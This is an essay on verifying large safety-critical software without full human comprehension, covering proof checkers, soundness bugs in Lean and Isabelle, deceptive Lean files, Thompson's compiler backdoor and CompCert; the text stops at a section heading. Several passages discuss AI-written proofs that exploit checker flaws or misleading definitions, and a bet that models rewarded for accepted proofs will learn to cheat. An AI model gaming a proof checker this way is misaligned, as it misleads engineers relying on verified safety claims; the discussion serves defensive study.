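# Formal verification of large safety-critical software without full human comprehension

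## What does it mean to verify software that no one fully understands?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a program meets a precisely stated specification in every case the model covers. Engineers use it where a fault could kill people or expose secrets, including in the programs that move an aircraft's control surfaces, in the kernel of an operating system (the core that controls memory and decides what each program may touch), and in compilers, which translate the code programmers write into instructions for a processor. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD*, a paper on software for artificial organs, Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trace program proofs back to the 1960s. They date the first safety cases built on proof (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) to around 1990. Since then, many of the programs have grown too large for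 any one person to read with understanding, but people still use them.

### How large the programs are

For the 777 airliner of the 1990s, Boeing and its suppliers wrote 2.5 million lines of new software, about six times as much as for any earlier Boeing airliner. Pehrson's *Software Development for the Boeing 777* puts the total at more than 4 million lines once bought-in and optional software is included, spread over 79 systems from suppliers around the world. Aviation Today (2008) reported more than 8 million lines for the later 787, and Military & Aerospace Electronics (2013) reported more than 10 million for the F-35 fighter. These figures are rough. Aviation Today put the 787 at about four times the 777, which fits neither of Boeing's counts for the 777.

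Compilers are larger still. GCC, a free compiler in use since the 1980s, has 16.8 million lines, of which 11.4 million are code and the rest comments and blanks, according to Open Hub, a site that tracks open-source projects. *LLVM-Bench* (2026) reports 53 million lines in about 160,000 files for LLVM, the other widely used open-source compiler framework. A listing of LLVM's source folders from about the end of 2024 adds up to only 34 million lines, about 25 million of them code, probably because the two counts include different files. Someone who read one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 35 years to read those 25 million lines once.

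"Understanding" such a program can mean several things. It can mean that one person understands all of it, which is possible for a routine of ten lines and perhaps, with months of effort, for a program of a few thousand.

In most large projects, each part has someone who understands it, but nobody understands all the parts together. The Linux Foundation's *Compiler Toolchains* page lists 21,351 contributors to LLVM. They can work this way because most changes are local. *LLVM-Bench* collects 423 real faults and their repairs, and the average repair touches three or four files and 130 lines. The weak points are where the maker of one part relies on something about another part that nobody wrote down. Aviation certification is largely a way of organising and recording this divided understanding.

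Some parts have been checked by a machine but never read by a person. A proof about a program can be far longer than the program, and once a proof checker (a small program that accepts or rejects each proof) has accepted it, there may be no practical reason for anyone to look at it again. A single product can contain a short routine that its author knows by heart, within a system that forty teams share and that relies on a proof no one has read.

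### Testing, inspection and proof

A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. Kurt Asmis, who directed the safety evaluation of software at Canada's nuclear regulator, explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* why this gives less assurance for software than for steel or concrete. When a reactor's containment building withstands 1.15 times its design pressure, engineers may conclude that it will withstand every lower pressure too. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can pass on two neighbouring inputs and fail on one between them, and a comma in place of a semicolon can disrupt a million lines of code. Nor can engineers test every input. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second.

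In an inspection, people read the code. Parnas (2002), in *Software Inspections We Can Trust*, lists reasons why ordinary reviews find so little: reviewers get too much information at once, no one has a clear individual duty, and saying "OK" is easier than finding a subtle error, especially since nobody reviews the approval. Lawford and Wassyng, writing about a reactor shutdown system with 84 inputs, say that tests cannot cover all the input cases and that there is too much detail for a person to catch everything by review.

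A proof covers all the inputs at once by reasoning about them as symbols. For that it needs two things in mathematical form. One is a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. The other is a semantics, a mathematical definition of what programs in the language, or instructions of the processor, do when they run. Parnas gives a compact account of how the two meet. A pair (R_P, C_P) describes a program P. The set R_P contains every pair of states (x, y) such that P, started in x, may stop in y; the set C_P contains the starting states from which P is certain to stop. A specification is a pair of the same kind, (R_S, C_S), and P satisfies it when

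C_S ⊆ C_P and R_P ⊆ R_S.

A program meets its specification if it stops whenever the specification requires it to and produces only results that the specification allows. The specification may also allow results that the program never produces. For example, if a value occurs several times in a list, a search specification can allow any of its positions, while a particular program always returns the last one.

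The pair (R_P, C_P) comes from the program's text and the semantics, so a proof about it concerns a model of the program rather than the chip running in the aircraft. If the semantics misdescribes the chip, or the compiler mistranslates the text, the aircraft may misbehave even though the proof is correct. The trusted base consists of everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved: the proof checker, the semantics, the hardware, some of the tools, and the specification itself.

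A person has to read the theorem, even if no one reads its proof, and know the application well enough to notice what the theorem leaves out. Suppose someone proves that whenever a search routine returns a position, the value it was looking for is at that position. A routine that always answers "not found" satisfies this theorem, and a proof checker will accept the proof because it is valid. Only a person who reads the theorem can notice that it doesn't require the routine to find the value if it is there.

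In current practice, trusted bases can be large. Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed efforts to verify zero-knowledge virtual machines, systems that produce a short cryptographic certificate that a program ran correctly. These efforts mostly proved one property, that the machines' equations rule out false results. They left important components unverified and relied on unproved steps to translate the real code into the model used in the proof.

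### A correct proof of a faulty program

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. Two variables, lo and hi, mark the first and last positions still in play, and the program computes the next position to look at as

mid = (lo + hi) / 2, rounded down.

A one-line proof shows that this is safe. If lo ≤ hi, then 2·lo ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2·hi, and halving gives lo ≤ mid ≤ hi, so the program never looks outside the array. After each look it moves lo to mid + 1 or hi to mid − 1, so the range shrinks and the search must end.

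For mathematical integers there is nothing to object to in this. Java's ordinary integers, however, have 32 bits and end at 2^31 − 1, or 2,147,483,647. When a sum goes beyond that, the processor keeps only the lowest 32 bits, which amounts to subtracting 2^32, and the result is negative. In May 2004 a user reported to the Java developers, in what is now an OpenJDK (2004) bug record, a search for the last element of an array of 1,100,000,000 bytes. Java stopped with an error about position −1,064,671,149. The arithmetic behind that number is easy to retrace, with hi staying at 1,099,999,999 throughout:

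| Look | lo | lo + hi | mid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,099,999,999 | 549,999,999 |
| 2 | 550,000,000 | 1,649,999,999 | 824,999,999 |
| 3 | 825,000,000 | 1,924,999,999 | 962,499,999 |
| 4 | 962,500,000 | 2,062,499,999 | 1,031,249,999 |
| 5 | 1,031,250,000 | 2,131,249,999 | 1,065,624,999 |
| 6 | 1,065,625,000 | 2,165,624,999, stored as −2,129,342,297 | −1,064,671,149 |

Five looks go well. At the sixth the true sum exceeds the limit by about 18 million.

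The proof needs one more precondition, lo + hi ≤ 2^31 − 1. The largest possible sum in an array of n elements is 2n − 2, so it is enough to require n ≤ 2^30, or 1,073,741,824 elements. The caller must then guarantee this limit. Alternatively, the program can use lo + (hi − lo) / 2, which equals (lo + hi) / 2 in ordinary arithmetic and has no intermediate result greater than hi.

Jon Bentley, a computer scientist known for teaching careful programming, published a column on writing correct programs in Communications of the ACM in December 1983 and the book *Programming Pearls* in 1986. In the book, he proves a binary search correct and then tests it, but the midpoint line contains this same fault. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported that the error had gone unnoticed there for two decades. Joshua Bloch had also written the version in Java's standard library, which contained the same error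 for about nine years before it broke someone's program. His first correction for C was also wrong because it let the sum overflow and then reinterpreted the bits. Addition follows different rules in school arithmetic, Java and C, and the C standard leaves the result of such an overflow undefined. Bloch amended the post in 2008 after a reader pointed this out.

Bloch concludes that proving a program correct is not enough and that one must also test it. That is good advice, but testing would hardly have helped here. It would have required arrays of a billion elements, which were not feasible in the 1980s. Even now Buchholz, who wrote Java's test for this bug, notes in a comment that a proper test needs too much memory, and suggests 25 gigabytes for anyone with a big enough machine. A proof over 32-bit arithmetic would have worked better, because it would have failed at the midpoint calculation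 until someone added the missing precondition.

### Reading everything: the Darlington shutdown software

Around 1990, Canadian engineers tried relying only on software that people had read. Ontario Hydro, a public utility, had built a four-reactor nuclear station at Darlington, east of Toronto. Each reactor had two independent shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a liquid poison. For the first time in Canada, software alone controlled the decision to shut down. The programs were small. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) gives about 20,000 lines of Fortran and Pascal and 6,000 lines of assembler, the notation closest to the machine's own instructions. Much of that was comments, and the rod system had only 1,362 executable lines of Fortran and 1,185 of assembler.

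The regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, could not tell from the documents whether the software did what it should. In 1987 it brought in David Parnas, a software engineer then at Queen's University, who advised restructuring the code. Ontario Hydro refused, arguing that the code had a good record and that rewriting it would bring new risks. Early in 1989 Parnas proposed inspecting the code with mathematical tables instead. *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* (Parnas, Asmis and Madey, 1991) describes the general approach, which is to systematically compare the program's behaviour with the engineering specification.

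Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) describe the process in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*. The utility and the reactor's designer first wrote down the required behaviour as tables. A team of analysts then produced a table for every subprogram in the code, giving each output directly in terms of the inputs, without intermediate variables. A separate team compared these tables with the required ones and investigated whether each mathematical difference changed the system's behaviour. Finally, the analysts explained the results to the regulator. Richard Taylor, a consultant who checked the work for the regulator, redid many of the proofs and questioned Ontario Hydro wherever the two versions differed.

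The team did almost all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. In the talk *Parnas Tables*, team member Kelly describes a subroutine for averaging detector readings whose 34 executable lines became about 21 pages of tables. Specifications, code and proofs together filled 25 three-inch binders for each of the two systems.

The inspection ran from August 1989 to February 1990 and took an estimated 35 person-years, according to Craigen and colleagues. The shutdown computers cost about 16 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of it for verification. Kelly estimates 18 million dollars or more for verification alone, by multiplying 60 people by 60 hours a week for a year at 100 dollars an hour. That figure is rough, and Craigen and colleagues mention at most 25 to 30 people working at one time. By either estimate, the delay cost more than the labour. Ontario Hydro was paying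 20 million dollars a month in interest on an idle station, and the software held up the licence for at least two or three months.

Opinions differ sharply on what the spending achieved. Kelly saw no increase in safety. Parnas told Craigen and colleagues that the review had exposed a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documentation, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Rick Hohendorf of Ontario Hydro, who led the work on the code tables, disliked some of the rules but still valued the exercise because it forced a detailed review of code that nobody outside the development group had ever examined closely. The discovery of a major error in a shutdown system is hard to reconcile with Kelly's view that safety did not improve.

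Kelly's other complaint, that the process ignored the operating system kernel, the compiler and the timing, is harder to answer. Wassyng and colleagues accept the point about the compiler in more general terms. They treat code as a mathematical object on the assumption that the language has well-defined semantics and that the compiler preserves them. So even though people had read every line, the verification still depended on a trusted base, meaning components assumed to be correct.

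The Board granted the full-power licence in February 1990 and told Ontario Hydro to redesign the software. Until then the utility could make no changes, because the regulator saw no way to judge a change without repeating the whole inspection. At Darlington's pace of about 740 lines per person-year, the 4 million lines of the Boeing 777 would take about 5,400 person-years to inspect, and the code of GCC about 15,000. Those estimates assume that the code does not change during the inspection, but LLVM developers fix a quarter of the faults recorded in *LLVM-Bench* within a day, and each fix changes the program.

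## Why trust a proof that no person has read?

At Darlington people did the checking by hand, but a proof assistant leaves that work to a program. Proof assistants such as Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean are systems for writing proofs in a formal language, and each has a proof checker at its core. The rest of the system, which can run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, helps to find proofs, and nobody has to trust it. If the search goes wrong, it either finds no proof or proposes a faulty one, which the checker rejects. The checker applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

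### Checking one step at a time

Suppose that opening a valve drains a tank, and that a draining tank sets off an alarm. Write A for "the valve opens", B for "the tank drains" and C for "the alarm sounds". The task is to prove A → C from A → B and B → C, where the arrow means "if ..., then ...". A very small checker could work with three rules:

- Assume: for any statement X, record X ⊢ X, meaning that X follows from the assumption X.
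- Apply: from X → Y and X, record Y, and keep the assumptions behind both.
- Discharge: if Y follows from assumptions that include X, record X → Y and drop X from the assumptions.

The proof then has six lines:

| Line | Recorded | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A → B ⊢ A → B | assume |
| 2 | B → C ⊢ B → C | assume |
| 3 | A ⊢ A | assume |
| 4 | A → B, A ⊢ B | apply line 1 to line 3 |
| 5 | A → B, B → C, A ⊢ C | apply line 2 to line 4 |
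| 6 | A → B, B → C ⊢ A → C | discharge A from line 5 |

At line 4, the checker confirms that line 1 has the form X → Y, then compares X with line 3 symbol by symbol. It needs no information about valves. If someone argues backwards, from a drained tank to an open valve, the checker compares A with B, finds that they differ, and rejects the step. Proofs about real programs contain millions of steps, and the checker handles each one in the same mechanical way.

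In the 1970s Robin Milner built a proof assistant called LCF, short for Logic for Computable Functions. Each inference rule is a function in the program, and only these functions can create a value of the type "theorem". Milner designed a programming language, ML, whose compiler rejects any other code that tries to create one. Even a search procedure full of mistakes can obtain a theorem only by calling these functions. LCF doesn't need to store the proof once it has created the theorem. Isabelle works this way, and so does HOL Light, which has a deliberately simple logic.

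The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn had taken another route in 1967 with Automath, which *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes as the first proof assistant of the family that now includes Rocq and Lean. These systems write down the whole proof as an object that a separate program can check. Under the de Bruijn criterion, those objects should be simple enough for a sceptic to write their own checker. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, gives the example of proving that 3 is odd. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k, so the proof consists of the number 1 and evidence that 3 = 2·1 + 1. The checker puts 1 in place of k, calculates the right side and gets 3. If the proof used 2 instead, the right side would be 5 and the check would fail.

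Checkers, which proof assistant developers usually call kernels, differ a good deal in size. The core of HOL Light has about 400 lines, which a patient reader can get through in a day. Lean's official checker has several thousand lines and Rocq's well over ten thousand, because their logics let users define complicated new kinds of data and because the checkers must do long calculations quickly. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that stored proofs take up so much memory that designers move more and more work into the checker to keep the proofs short.

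### Certificates from untrusted solvers

Many verification tools pass their hardest problems to a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions. To show that a program never divides by zero, a tool can have the solver search for inputs that would cause such a division. If the solver finds any, anyone can try them. A report that none exist is harder to confirm, because with 100 yes-or-no variables it covers 2^100 combinations. The solver should therefore also supply a certificate, evidence that a much simpler program can check.

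Take four conditions on two variables:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

No choice of a and b satisfies all four conditions, and the single line "b must be true" is enough to certify this. To confirm that line, the checker assumes that b is false. Condition 1 then forces a to be true, and condition 3 forces b to be true, which contradicts the assumption. Once b is known to be true, condition 2 forces a to be true and condition 4 forces it to be false, so there is no solution. The solver may have tried a million dead ends before it found the useful line, but the checker never has to guess, because each condition it uses has only one way left to hold.

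Certificates can be too large for a person to read. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used solvers to settle a question about colouring the whole numbers. The certificate took up about 200 terabytes, and a program checked it.

Without a certificate, a user has to trust the whole solver. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug its team found and fixed in cvc5, a solver many verification tools use. A misplaced overflow check could make cvc5 return a wrong answer, and a tool could then pass a faulty zero-knowledge program as verified.

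### The objection of 1979

The best-known attack on program proofs is De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), which argues that a written proof is only the first step towards believing a theorem. A mathematician explains a new proof to colleagues, who restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, finding errors along the way. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any map, stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. In another case, American and Japanese topologists published contradictory results about the same object. Neither side could find the error in the other's calculations, and the Japanese team reconsidered its result only after a third group's proof agreed with the Americans'.

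"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that program proofs can never go through the social process by which mathematicians check proofs, because they are long and involved without being deep. In the paper's imagined example, a programmer gives an automatic verifier 300 lines of code and comes back hours later to 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". "Nobody is ever going to read it," the paper says of such a proof, so people can only take it on faith or ignore it.

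Some of the paper's other arguments don't depend on whether anyone reads the proof. Requirements start out informal, so the step from them to a formal specification must also be informal. Real systems, such as the French railways' payroll with its more than 3,000 pay rates, have long, odd specifications that change all the time. A proof about one version of a program may be useless for another that differs by a line. People who believe that a program cannot fail also tend to remove its safety margins. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, left out special provisions for handling errors because verified programs should not contain errors.

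Many practitioners were delighted. Allan Pomerantz, who managed business computing at a Philadelphia company, wrote to the editors in 1979 that this was the first article he had enjoyed in their journal since he joined the association in 1973. It had explained to him why he need not look for proofs of his programs. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport also wrote in, and in a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* he says that the authors made excellent observations but drew the wrong conclusions. He objects above all to the two opponents they chose, a practical engineer who ignores verification and a naive enthusiast who expects everything from it, though he concedes that there were quite a few such enthusiasts. The argument was still going on in 2010, when Moshe Vardi called the paper misguided in an editorial and its surviving authors took this badly (Donaldson, 2010).

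### Which premises survive

A machine-checked proof can carry weight even if no person has read it. People read proofs to look for wrong steps and to learn why the theorem is true. A checker finds wrong steps far better than readers do. The flaw in Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem survived for eleven years, but a checker such as Rocq would have rejected the faulty step because it matched no rule. Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem in Rocq in 2005, about 60,000 lines long. Understanding why a theorem is true matters a great deal in mathematics but less for a flight-control program, whose users want to know that it works.

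De Millo and colleagues also ruled out automatic verifiers. They relied on results about the length of formal proofs, including a calculation that a computer able to decide every formula of up to a thousand bits in one simple theory would have to fill the universe. A verifier, however, only has to handle formulas from programs that people wrote for a reason, usually with some idea of why they work, and it can be given help. In August 2026 the verification specialist Gavran reviewed six of the 1979 arguments in an essay that Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) summarises. Gavran considers the argument against automatic verifiers plausible for its time but now largely overtaken, and cites a recent Lean proof, written with AI help, that a protocol for reaching agreement among unreliable computers is safe.

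Proofs can also carry over from one program to another, despite earlier claims that they do not. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how a language model adapted the existing proof for one compiler step to a different step. The new proof was about 7,800 lines long and took four days.

The step from an informal requirement to a formal statement is as informal as it was in 1979. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make this point about mathematics, where AI systems now translate written proofs into Lean. Their main example is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They show that the Lean version does not follow the written argument, so Lean's acceptance of it is no evidence for that argument. This mismatch matters less for software, because an engineer needs a correct theorem about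 the program, whether or not the proof follows anyone's original reasoning. But the theorem also came from an informal requirement, and no checker can compare the two.

Gavran seems too quick on two points. De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof has value only if the program and the specification come from independent sources, and that in practice people adjust each to fit the other. Gavran finds this weak because a person still decides which of the two to change. But if that person has misunderstood the requirement, the same mistake can end up in both, and the proof will still succeed. Gavran also dismisses the worry that a "VERIFIED" stamp makes people careless, saying it assumes the worst of engineers. Some evidence for the worry comes from Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle. Replying to Schmalz (2012) on the Isabelle mailing list, he wrote that he had never seen a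 fault in a proof assistant spoil a piece of work, but that unrealistic models, wrong axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties had spoilt many. In those cases, people had relied on a valid proof without checking carefully enough what it assumed and proved.

Gavran accepts the broadest of the old arguments, that reliability also requires good design, review and layers of defence. Few people in verification would now disagree. The social process that De Millo and colleagues described still goes on. People seldom read the long proofs, but they read theorem statements, reuse each other's libraries and try to break the checkers.

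### Flaws in the checkers themselves

All the well-known proof assistants have had soundness bugs, which let the checker accept a proof of a contradiction. Even one is serious because, in ordinary logic, any claim can be proved from a contradiction, including the claim that an autopilot is safe. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote in *Coq Coq Correct!* (2020) that one critical bug had been found in Rocq every year on average.

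In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu described two definitions that Isabelle accepted even though together they lead to a contradiction. The first defines a type T whose only elements are the value "true" and a yes-or-no value c. The second defines c to mean "T has more than one element". If c is true, the two elements are the same, so T has one element and c is false. If c is false, T has two elements and c is true. Isabelle checked for circular definitions at the time, but it missed circles that ran through a type and a value together. Later versions reject the two definitions.

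On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers repaired a flaw that, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. To exploit it, an attacker had to run malicious code in the same process as the checker, where there were already simpler ways to cheat. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found an exception. The "disproof" passed both Lean's checker and nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

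*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains how the Collatz file passed both Lean's checker and Nanoda. When a new kind of data contains another kind, Lean's checker builds a simplified helper definition and checks that. The helper omits any argument that none of the data's fields mention, so Lean's checker never checked those arguments. Nanoda did check them, but an unrelated bug made it accept a certain kind of malformed expression, and the Collatz file had such an expression in an omitted argument. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction, and the developers pushed a first repair an hour after the report.

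Paulson concludes from this that storing proofs for a second checker is like towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't start either. He says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own checker had missed, but de Moura had described one from 2022 in a post that March. The Collatz episode is also better evidence for second checkers than Paulson allows. The nanoda team had fixed its bug about a week before the Lean bug became public, so a current copy of nanoda would have rejected the false proof.

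So far, these flaws do not seem to have undermined any real result. In *Talk on Formal Verification*, a 2016 exchange on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics, one contributor knew of no published machine proof of a theorem that turned out to be false. The usual explanation is that people find soundness bugs by looking for them. Someone writing a proof in good faith would have to trigger a bug in an obscure part of the logic by accident, and even then the theorem might still be true. That argument is good as long as people write proofs honestly, but it is much less reassuring when a program writes the proof and was rewarded in training for whatever the checker accepts.

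### Proofs that pass and still mislead

Misleading a reader is usually much easier than breaking a checker. Every proof assistant lets users leave a gap to fill in later. They mark it with "sorry" in Lean and Isabelle or "Admitted" in Rocq, and the system then treats the unproved statement as true. Users can also add axioms, which the checker accepts without proof. Some axioms are standard and harmless, and a user may have a good reason to assume an important earlier result that would take years to formalise. But Rute (2025), a regular in Lean's user forum, judges that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

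Lean can list every axiom and gap behind a theorem, so these are easy to find. Misleading definitions are much harder to catch. *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, presents seven small Lean files that all build successfully. One is honest and proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six deceptive files. A third makes Lean skip checking the proof, which is discovered when a separate checker replays it. The other three pass every automatic check, including the independent checker nanoda, because they change what the symbols in the statement mean. Their proofs are valid, but they prove different statements from the ones they appear to prove, and someone has to read the definitions to notice.

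Faults elsewhere in the system can also produce a false success. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean displaying blue tick marks next to a nonsensical proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. The checker's rules were sound, but the security company had found a bug in a low-level function that extracts pieces of text. The bug was in all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1.

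### Checking the checker

For proofs from an untrusted author, Lean's developers recommend Comparator. A person writes the theorem statement in one file, and the untrusted author supplies a proof in another. Comparator processes the second file in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and outputs only a list of definitions and proof steps, with no runnable code. It then checks that the theorem statement matches the person's version and passes the proof to a checker. This would have stopped the trick of 22 July. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator would not have stopped the Collatz trick, because the fault lay in the checker's own rules for data types. The notes to a later release list further flaws of that sort, which get past Comparator unless the user also runs an outside checker such as nanoda.

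Many outside checkers now exist. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, a public test page, shows how 19 programs handle the trick behind the Collatz file. Fifteen reject it, two give no verdict, and two accept it. Of the two that accept it, one is an old version of Lean's checker and the other reads the file without checking any steps. These results date from after the repairs, so they don't show how many of the checkers would have caught the trick in July. Outside checkers can also be less independent than they look. Lean4Lean, a checker that Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean, had the same fault as the official one because he had carried over that part of the design.

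A more ambitious defence is to prove that a checker is correct. With MetaRocq, Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Rocq's logic inside Rocq and proved that it accepts only what the written rules allow. Carneiro is doing the same for Lean with Lean4Lean, but the proof did not yet cover the data types that caused the trouble in July. De Moura expects that finishing this part would have exposed the bug. The proof for Candle, a version of HOL Light that Kumar helped to write, extends to the machine code that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

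By October 2026 Lean also had a checker of this kind. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, introduces con-leche, which is written in Lean. The language model Claude wrote the program and its proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of mathematical objects for which all the accepted statements are true. No such collection can satisfy a contradiction, so con-leche can never accept one. It checks Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds and executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official checker.

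Any proof that a checker is sound has to assume something from outside, because a consistent logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel showed in 1931. The MetaRocq proof assumes that calculations in Rocq's logic always end. The con-leche proof assumes that the set theory supplying its model is consistent. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) compare Lean's logic with the standard axioms of set theory plus the assumption that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite set. The two systems prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, which are enough to express most claims about programs. Mathematicians have studied axioms of this kind for decades without finding a contradiction, which is a good reason to rely on them but does not prove that they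 are consistent.

The evidence is also circular, because Lean's official checker checked the proof about con-leche. That checker had contained a serious flaw a few months earlier. An undiscovered flaw would do harm here only if the con-leche proof happened to depend on it and con-leche were itself wrong, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (2026), two verification specialists who sign as Max and Thomas bet 256 dollars on whether an AI-written Lean proof will fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, and experienced Lean programmers must discuss it and take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. Max expects this to happen because training that rewards accepted proofs will teach models to cheat. Thomas also expects more bugs, but he thinks that cheating requires unusual code that stands out, and that experts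 can examine an exported proof from so many angles that no trick will survive for long. He admits that he has given less thought to theorem statements that are wrong from the start. Given Sonny's three files, Max seems most likely to win with a proof of such a statement.

### Thompson's remainder

Even a checker with a perfect proof has to run on a computer, and some compiler turned its code into instructions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, why this is a problem. Thompson described three steps:

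1. Change a compiler so that it recognises the program that checks passwords at login, and adds a secret password whenever it translates that program.
2. Change the compiler again so that it also recognises its own source code, and inserts both changes whenever it translates that.
3. Build the compiler once from this altered source, install it, and put the clean source back.

From then on, anyone who rebuilds the compiler from the clean source gets another corrupted compiler, and the corruption does not appear in the source of either program. A compiler corrupted in the same way could detect when it is compiling a proof checker and make the checker accept one particular false theorem, while every proof about the checker's source code remained valid.

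In 2005, David Wheeler proposed a test that he called diverse double-compiling. An unrelated second compiler translates the clean source of the suspect compiler, and the resulting program then translates the same source again. If the final program matches the suspect compiler bit for bit, the suspect compiler corresponds to its source, unless the second compiler contains the same trick. The test needs compilers that always produce the same output from the same input, and it still requires trust in the second compiler.

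Lean's developers use similar reasoning. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, a language with its own compiler, and then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. De Moura expects any remaining errors to lie in Lean's compiler or in its runtime, the support code that every Lean program relies on, where *Who Watches the Watchers* had already reported a flaw. Rust's compiler is unlikely to contain the same error, so a proof that passes both checkers is fairly safe from accidents of this kind. The argument is weaker against an attacker, because someone who can corrupt one compiler may be able to corrupt both. Neither checker examines the processor, and Candle's proof also assumes that the hardware works as described.

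Stored proofs give some protection against a compromised computer. A user who distrusts one computer can recheck the proof file on another that has a different processor and a checker written by a different team. To make everyone accept a false theorem, an attacker would have to corrupt every machine on which anyone might check the proof.

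## How was an optimizing compiler proved correct?

Compilers can mistranslate programs even when no one has tampered with them. In 2008 the Linux system Ubuntu shipped a version of GCC that mistranslated a five-line C function. The function checks whether 1 is greater than 255, so it should return 0, but the compiled version returned 1. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes this bug and others.

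To guard against such errors, makers of safety-critical software have often switched off the compiler's optimisations, which make code faster or smaller, and reviewed the machine code by hand. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) that these reviews are expensive and that the programs run more slowly without the optimisations.

Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at Inria, France's national institute for computing research, set out to prove a compiler correct. Their compiler, CompCert, translates C into assembly code, the readable form of a processor's instructions. It first targeted the PowerPC, a processor common in aircraft, and its manual now also lists ARM, x86 and RISC-V. The team wrote most of CompCert in Rocq's programming language so they could prove theorems directly about the compiler's source code.

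### The theorem and its exception

Write S for a source program, T for its translation, and S ⇓ B for "S runs with observable behaviour B". Comp(S) = OK(T) means that the compiler accepts S and produces T. Leroy's theorem is that, for all S, T and B,

if Comp(S) = OK(T), S ⇓ B and B ∉ Wrong, then T ⇓ B.

The set Wrong contains the behaviours in which a program does something with no defined meaning, such as dividing an integer by zero or reading past the end of an array. Semantic preservation means that a program that never does this behaves the same after compilation as before.

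In CompCert's *Context and motivations*, a program's observable behavior includes whether it stops, runs forever or ends in an error, its input and output, and its use of "volatile" variables, which can stand for hardware such as a sensor. Running time and memory use do not count. The theorem would therefore still hold if a flight-control program calculated the right rudder angle a second too late, so Kelly's complaint about timing at Darlington applies here too.

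The compiler may also reject a program, for example one with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables in a single function. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. Only ordinary testing can show whether CompCert accepts the programs people need.

The exception for undefined behaviour allows some optimisations that change what a program does. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a good compiler removes the division, and the compiled program continues where the source would have failed. A theorem that required identical behaviour in every case would rule this out. In the manual's current wording, the compiled code's behaviour "improves on" one of the behaviours the source allows. Either the two behaviours are the same, or the source goes wrong and they are the same up to the error, after which the compiled program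 may do anything.

In the faulty binary search, for instance, Leroy's semantics gives the overflowing sum a definite value, so the overflow itself does not make the program go wrong. The program goes wrong when it then reads the array at a negative position, and from there on the theorem gives no guarantee. Someone must therefore show by other means that the source never goes wrong. Once that is shown, any specification that holds for every behaviour of the source also holds for the compiled code.

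### Simulation on a stack machine

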